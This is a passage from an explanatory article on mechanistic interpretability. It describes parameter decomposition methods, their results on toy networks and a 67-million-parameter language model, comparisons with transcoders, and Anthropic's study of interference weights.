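Seven parts, one for each day, would look sparser, but they would add up to 3.5 times the original weights, which breaks the first demand. Each part would read the direction of one day and write the direction of the day three days later, so Friday would need only the part that writes Monday. But because the seven directions overlap, switching on all seven parts turns Friday into Monday at 3.5 times the right length.

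The third demand rules out the seven parts and leaves the two, even if someone adds filler parts to repair the sum. The filler subtracts 2.5 times the rotation and is supposedly unnecessary for every input. Friday then comes out right when only its own part is on, and also when every part is on. But if someone keeps the filler and removes the other six days, the result is −1.5 times Monday, which points in the opposite direction.

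Suppose a different layer has seven neurons, each of which detects one day and fires above a threshold of 0.7. On a Friday, the Thursday neuron receives 0.62 if its part is present and 0 if not. Both values are below the threshold, so removing the part does not change the neuron's output. The same is true for the other five days, so each input needs only one part. Seven parts therefore meet the demands best for this layer, although the activation vectors, and so an autoencoder's latents, are the same as before.

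The same arithmetic excludes "giraffe" as a part of the animal-drawing network. A split by animal would have a thousand parts, each of which reads one animal's direction and writes everything the layer would write for that animal. If the animals are spread evenly over their fifty dimensions, these parts add up to twenty times the original weights (1,000 divided by 50). In the thousand-animals model, the method should keep attribute parts for the circuits that read attributes. It should also keep animal parts for the lookup circuits, provided that their thresholds hide the overlap between animals.

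### Three versions of the method

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) bases the first version of the method on the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the shortest description of some data is the best one. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is accurate but very long. An account of how the network handles one input can be much shorter if it mentions only the mechanisms in use and each is simple. Simplicity has to be a separate requirement because otherwise the whole network would count as a single mechanism.

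This version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and splits it into components, each as long as the original vector. A component can therefore span several layers, as a network's knowledge that the sky is blue might. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, adds up the k components that matter most, and trains this sum to give the same output as the whole network. A further penalty favours components with low-rank matrices.

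Braun and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of toy model. One was the network that stores five features as a pentagon, another computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and the third spread such neurons over two layers. The method recovered the expected mechanisms with small errors, but it was impractical for anything larger. Every component took up as much memory as the entire network, the results were good only for a narrow range of settings, including k, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

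Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with all three problems in June 2025. They replaced the full-length components with rank-one parts that each belong to one matrix, and left it for later to group parts that work together. In place of k and the gradients, they trained a small network for each part to predict its importance g on the current input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method keeps only a fraction m of each part:

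m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.

A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between absent and whole. Training penalises both high importance values and changes in the output, so importance should stay high only for the parts that the output depends on.

In the pentagon network, the parts pointed in the same directions as the true weights, with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and had 99 per cent of their length. The earlier method had shrunk them to about 90 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an extra matrix that passes the two hidden numbers on unchanged. The method could use up to 20 parts for each matrix, but it used five for the matrix that writes the five features and two for the extra matrix, as the weekday example predicts. The attribution-based method failed on this network.

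The two parts of the extra matrix are not unique, however. Any two directions that span the plane would do equally well, because both parts are always in use. The fifty attributes of the drawing network could have the same problem. If each drawing needs all fifty, the method should find the right fifty-dimensional space and avoid "giraffe", but it could just as well return fifty arbitrary mixtures of the attributes as "furriness" and "size". To separate the attributes, it needs inputs on which the network uses only some of them. The thousand-animals model is easier in this respect, because a rule about allergies matters in only a few texts.

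The network with 100 functions shows that the correct decomposition may be unknown even for a toy model. Bushnaq and colleagues were initially unsure whether its output matrix contained one mechanism for each function or a single mechanism for all of them. The attribution-based method had returned 100 components. The stochastic method returned 50 parts that were nearly always active together, and the team now believes the earlier result came from a bad choice of k. But the stochastic method also split the matrix into roughly one part per function when they set the penalty on importance too high. The parts then reproduced the network's output poorly, which was a warning sign.

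The third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, appeared in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). Random removal tests mostly show what happens on average. For a language model, the team produced decompositions that looked good under random removal, but a deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal made the model worse than random. The new method therefore searches for the most damaging combination during training.

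The opponent must not be too strong. If a network has many circuits in superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, and this noise normally cancels out. An opponent allowed to choose a different combination for each input could remove the circuits whose noise is negative and keep the rest, which would change the output even if the decomposition were correct. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the opponent use one combination for a whole batch of texts, because a combination that does damage across many texts is more likely to expose a real fault.

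The team also found parts that did two unrelated jobs, often one when the incoming value was positive and another when it was negative. The penalty on importance doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for one part needed by 64 tokens as for two parts each needed by 32. The new version adds a term of the form s log₂(1 + s), where s is roughly the number of tokens in a batch that need the part. This term is about 385 for the single part and about 323 in total for the two narrower parts, so training favours separating the two jobs.

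### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on a large collection of English text and code. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP blocks, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts, of which an average of 205 were needed per token.

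The parts nearly add up to the original weights, but using only the needed ones makes the model noticeably worse:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts present | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

Using only the needed parts, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10 per cent for GPT-4 when an autoencoder with 16 million latents replaced one layer's activations. The comparison is rough because the models differ greatly in size and training.

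The third demand is met only in part. When the opponent searched for a damaging combination for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete resistance desirable, for the reason about noise given earlier, but they think a much better result is possible. They have no principled way to decide how much resistance is enough.

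#### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts that parameter decomposition found in the MLP blocks with the latents of transcoders, including cross-layer ones. Under the usual training methods, parameter decomposition preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level they tested, using three ways of counting active units. But they trained the decomposition to preserve the model's final predictions, while ordinary transcoders learn to reproduce each block's output.

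They therefore trained transcoders on the final predictions too, and the clear lead disappeared. The table shows how much the loss rose when each method replaced all four MLP blocks. In one test, each block received inputs containing errors from the earlier replacements, and in the other it received the original model's inputs.

| Method | Inputs with earlier errors | Original inputs |
|---|---|---|
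| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Each kind of transcoder did best when tested under its own training conditions and very badly under the other's. Transcoders that reproduced what each block does should pass both tests, so Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. The parts of the weights did about equally well in both tests, which is better evidence that they capture the blocks' own computation than a low loss in one test would be.

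The parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents on a test of interpretability, and better than the latents of transcoders trained on final predictions. The test gave a language model several texts on which a part or latent was active and one on which it was not, and the model had to pick out the odd one. The scores exclude importance values below 0.1. When those values were included, the parts scored much lower. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the cut-off by pointing out that the small values contribute very little to the decomposed model's predictions.

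#### Splitting and agreement between runs

The decomposition and the transcoders differed most clearly in feature splitting. When the team gave the decomposition half, twice or four times its usual number of parts, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 by the measure they chose for this test. Transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. The third demand explains why the decomposition's count stayed stable, since a narrow part that only repeats some of a broader mechanism would interfere on other inputs, as the seven weekday parts do.

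A second test is weaker evidence for this than the stable number of parts in use. In the smaller transcoder dictionary, 57 per cent of latents had more than one close match in the larger one, which suggests splitting. Only 2.7 per cent of the decomposition's parts had more than one. But those parts generally had low similarity across runs, and parts with no close match lower the figure whether or not splitting occurs.

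Runs from different random starts also produced rather different parts. A part's closest match in another run had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the direction it reads and 0.48 for the direction it writes. The average was 0.28 for whole parts, which must match in both directions. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81, and transcoders trained on final predictions scored 0.44. Random parts scored 0.13 for single directions, so the runs did agree to some extent.

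Low agreement counts against the idea that the method recovers a single correct list. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network might have many equally good decompositions. If they are right, that would also weaken the original complaint against autoencoders, whose results vary from run to run too.

#### Parts of the attention layers

The method also splits up attention blocks, which transcoders don't cover. Each attention block consists of several heads, and each head separately determines which earlier tokens to draw information from. Many of the parts spanned several heads. In the second layer, one part that acts on the current token and another that acts on earlier tokens together directed attention to the most recent tokens. Removing the part that acts on the current token sharply reduced this attention in all the heads that normally showed it.

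The network needed these two parts on 97 per cent and nearly 100 per cent of tokens, respectively. Smith had argued that a sparse autoencoder can easily miss a rule that applies to every input. This rule almost always applies, and the decomposition gave it its own parts.

Another part responded strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but the network needed it mostly when the verb followed a word like "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem", and usually not in "she is". The part influences the output only if an earlier token supplies the matching signal. Someone who looked only at its activity would call it a detector for such verbs, so it is a small, real example of the difference between what a unit responds to and what the network uses it for.

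### How "princess" leads to "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model gets from "The princess lost" to "her", which it predicts with a probability of 0.59. They searched for the smallest set of parts that would preserve this prediction, again using an opponent to test the parts left out. The resulting set had 150 parts, and most of the strongest influence ran along two paths.

One path begins at the token "princess". Parts in the first layer's MLP block respond to it, and one of them also responds to female names and other words about women. In the last layer, attention carries this information to the token "lost", where another part raises the probability of "her". Removing that part from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". The other path begins at "lost", detects a verb, and raises the probability of pronouns in general.

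The first path seems to carry an attribute, femaleness, rather than "princess" as a unit. The same few parts also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". This fits Bushnaq's picture of attributes shared by many words. The evidence is imperfect, though, because the first-layer part that responds to words about women is also active in unrelated contexts, including scientific ones.

When the team replaced "princess" with "prince", the search returned many of the same parts but not the path for femaleness. The parts that led to "his" were active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the team used only the most important of these parts on the princess sentence, the model again predicted "his". The model seems to predict "his" by default and to need a specific signal to predict "her".

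The example also shows that a small circuit can be misleading. Without the opponent, the search returned six parts, which predicted "her" with a probability of 0.90, higher than the full model's. But when the opponent could bring back damaging combinations of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the right word, but they leave out much of what determines whether the model predicts "her" or another word. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, since the same kind of test lowered its probability for "her" to 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues also did not try to explain every part in that set.

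### Changing the model by hand

If a part is a separate mechanism, someone should be able to change it without retraining the model. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. In one of these parts, they replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the probability of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

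For comparison, the team trained LoRA adapters to make the same change with few side effects. At the same success rate, an adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text in the dataset more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit. The team says that it chose the task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons, and that the edit was the first one it tried.

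The decomposition also supplied the adapters' training examples, which were the places where the model needed the chosen part. Without it, a practitioner would have had to find examples another way, which is easy for emoticons but could be hard for a behaviour that can't be found by searching the text. The team sees the most promise for manual edits in those harder cases.

The edit is better evidence for the part's label than a similar edit of a latent would be. Pushing an activation vector along a latent may imitate an effect that the network normally produces by other means. The part, however, was already one of the terms that make up the weights, and the edit changed what the model writes when that term is active. The edit still doesn't show that the part is an elementary unit, since five other parts also respond to emoticons.

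### What the method takes for granted

Parameter decomposition makes fewer assumptions about representations than an autoencoder. It doesn't require activation vectors to be sums of features, and groups of parts can handle a quantity with several dimensions. But it assumes that a network uses different parts of its weights on different inputs, so it can't separate the parts of a network that uses all of them on every input.

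The decomposition also depends on the data, because the method uses only inputs from a chosen collection to test whether the network needs a part. Suppose the imagined printing program is a network, and every page in the collection has A4 proportions, with the height 1.41 times the width. One part could then measure the overall size of the page, along the direction (1, 1.41), and a second could measure deviations from those proportions. Since no page in the collection deviates, the second part can always be removed. This split therefore needs only one part per page, instead of the two needed when width and height have separate parts.

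The method would therefore favor a unit that comes from the recordings, even though the network would handle a square page correctly. The first requirement keeps the second part in the list, so all the parts together would still print the square page, but the description of what the network normally uses would leave that part out. The problem is narrower than for an autoencoder, which can also pick up curves and clusters, but decomposing the weights doesn't remove it.

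Description length is a sensible criterion for choosing between decompositions, but the researcher still has to decide what to count. Bushnaq and colleagues group parts using a simple scheme in which naming one of 10,000 parts takes about 13 bits, so listing the 205 parts that an average token needs takes about 2,700 bits. If two parts always work together, naming them as one group saves about 13 bits each time. But a group of many parts is harder to understand, and the researcher sets a number that determines how heavily this counts.

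A short list of weights can still need a long explanation of the computation, because two parts that are simple by themselves can interact in complicated ways inside a neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of their description a proxy for what they want. They see no reason to think that rank-one parts and the penalty on frequent use are the best measure of simplicity, and they describe finding a general measure as an open problem. Their diagrams of the princess sentence show how strongly one part influences another on that input, but not the function that connects them.

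The study examines only one small language model in detail, and the method takes considerable compute. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts each part's importance has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model under study. Nobody knows yet whether the results would look the same in a model as large as those companies use.

None of these toy models covers the thousand-animals case, in which circuits in one network read both the animals and the attributes. The pentagon network with the extra matrix comes closest, because one of its matrices uses the vectors as five features and another uses them as a plane. But the plane contains no meaningful attributes, and the two uses belong to different matrices. Someone could easily test the thousand-animals case directly by writing the weights by hand and checking whether the method returns the directions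 that the circuits read.

Toy models also can't settle whether a trained language model has true mechanisms to find. Bushnaq and colleagues write that parts meeting all their demands would be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that one would first have to accept, philosophically, that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The demands define a good set of parts, but they don't guarantee that a trained language model has exactly one such set, or any.

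### Keeping the features and sorting the connections

Researchers at Anthropic have studied weights while still using features of the activations. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) took a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 latents. They then calculated how strongly each unit (input token, position in the text, latent or output token) acts on every other. They call each connection a virtual weight, and the model has about 331 million of them.

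All these connections pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so they can't vary independently. Strengthening a useful connection also changes useless ones. For example, the model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights.

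This finding doesn't depend on the transcoder, because the connection runs directly from input token to output token. It also complicates the idea that researchers can simply read a network's algorithm off its weights. In another case, the largest positive direct inputs to a latent for line breaks came from positions in the text, but attention offset them almost exactly, so the total was nearly constant. Someone who looked at only one set of connections would have concluded that the latent depends heavily on position.

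Turner and colleagues therefore measure two things for each connection. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions over a large body of text. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, which is negative for a harmful connection. A connection's size was a poor predictor of either. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

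Removing the least effective 70 per cent of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Much of the apparent wiring is therefore irrelevant to what the model does, but the remaining connections were still far too many to read. In a random sample, about 48 per cent of connections were helpful on average, and even a strict count left tens of millions of them in a model with 2.9 million parameters. About 2.4 per cent of connections would account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, but that would still be more than twice the number of parameters in the original model.

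Turner and colleagues doubt that ranking connections better would help much. They suspect that tokens and latents are the wrong units, and that the same model might need far fewer connections if described in terms of, say, languages and parts of speech. Bushnaq's thousand animals would produce the same dense connections, because in a diagram of animals a neuron that reads size is connected to all of them, and every connection can be helpful. The tiny model's dense connections don't prove that it has this structure, because imperfect latents or a truly complicated computation could also cause them.

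Parameter decomposition doesn't avoid interference either. The direction one part writes to the residual stream can overlap by accident with the direction a later part reads, just as latents can overlap. The removal tests show which parts the model needs on a given input, but a researcher who wants a general diagram of how the parts work together would still have to separate the connections that matter from those that don't.
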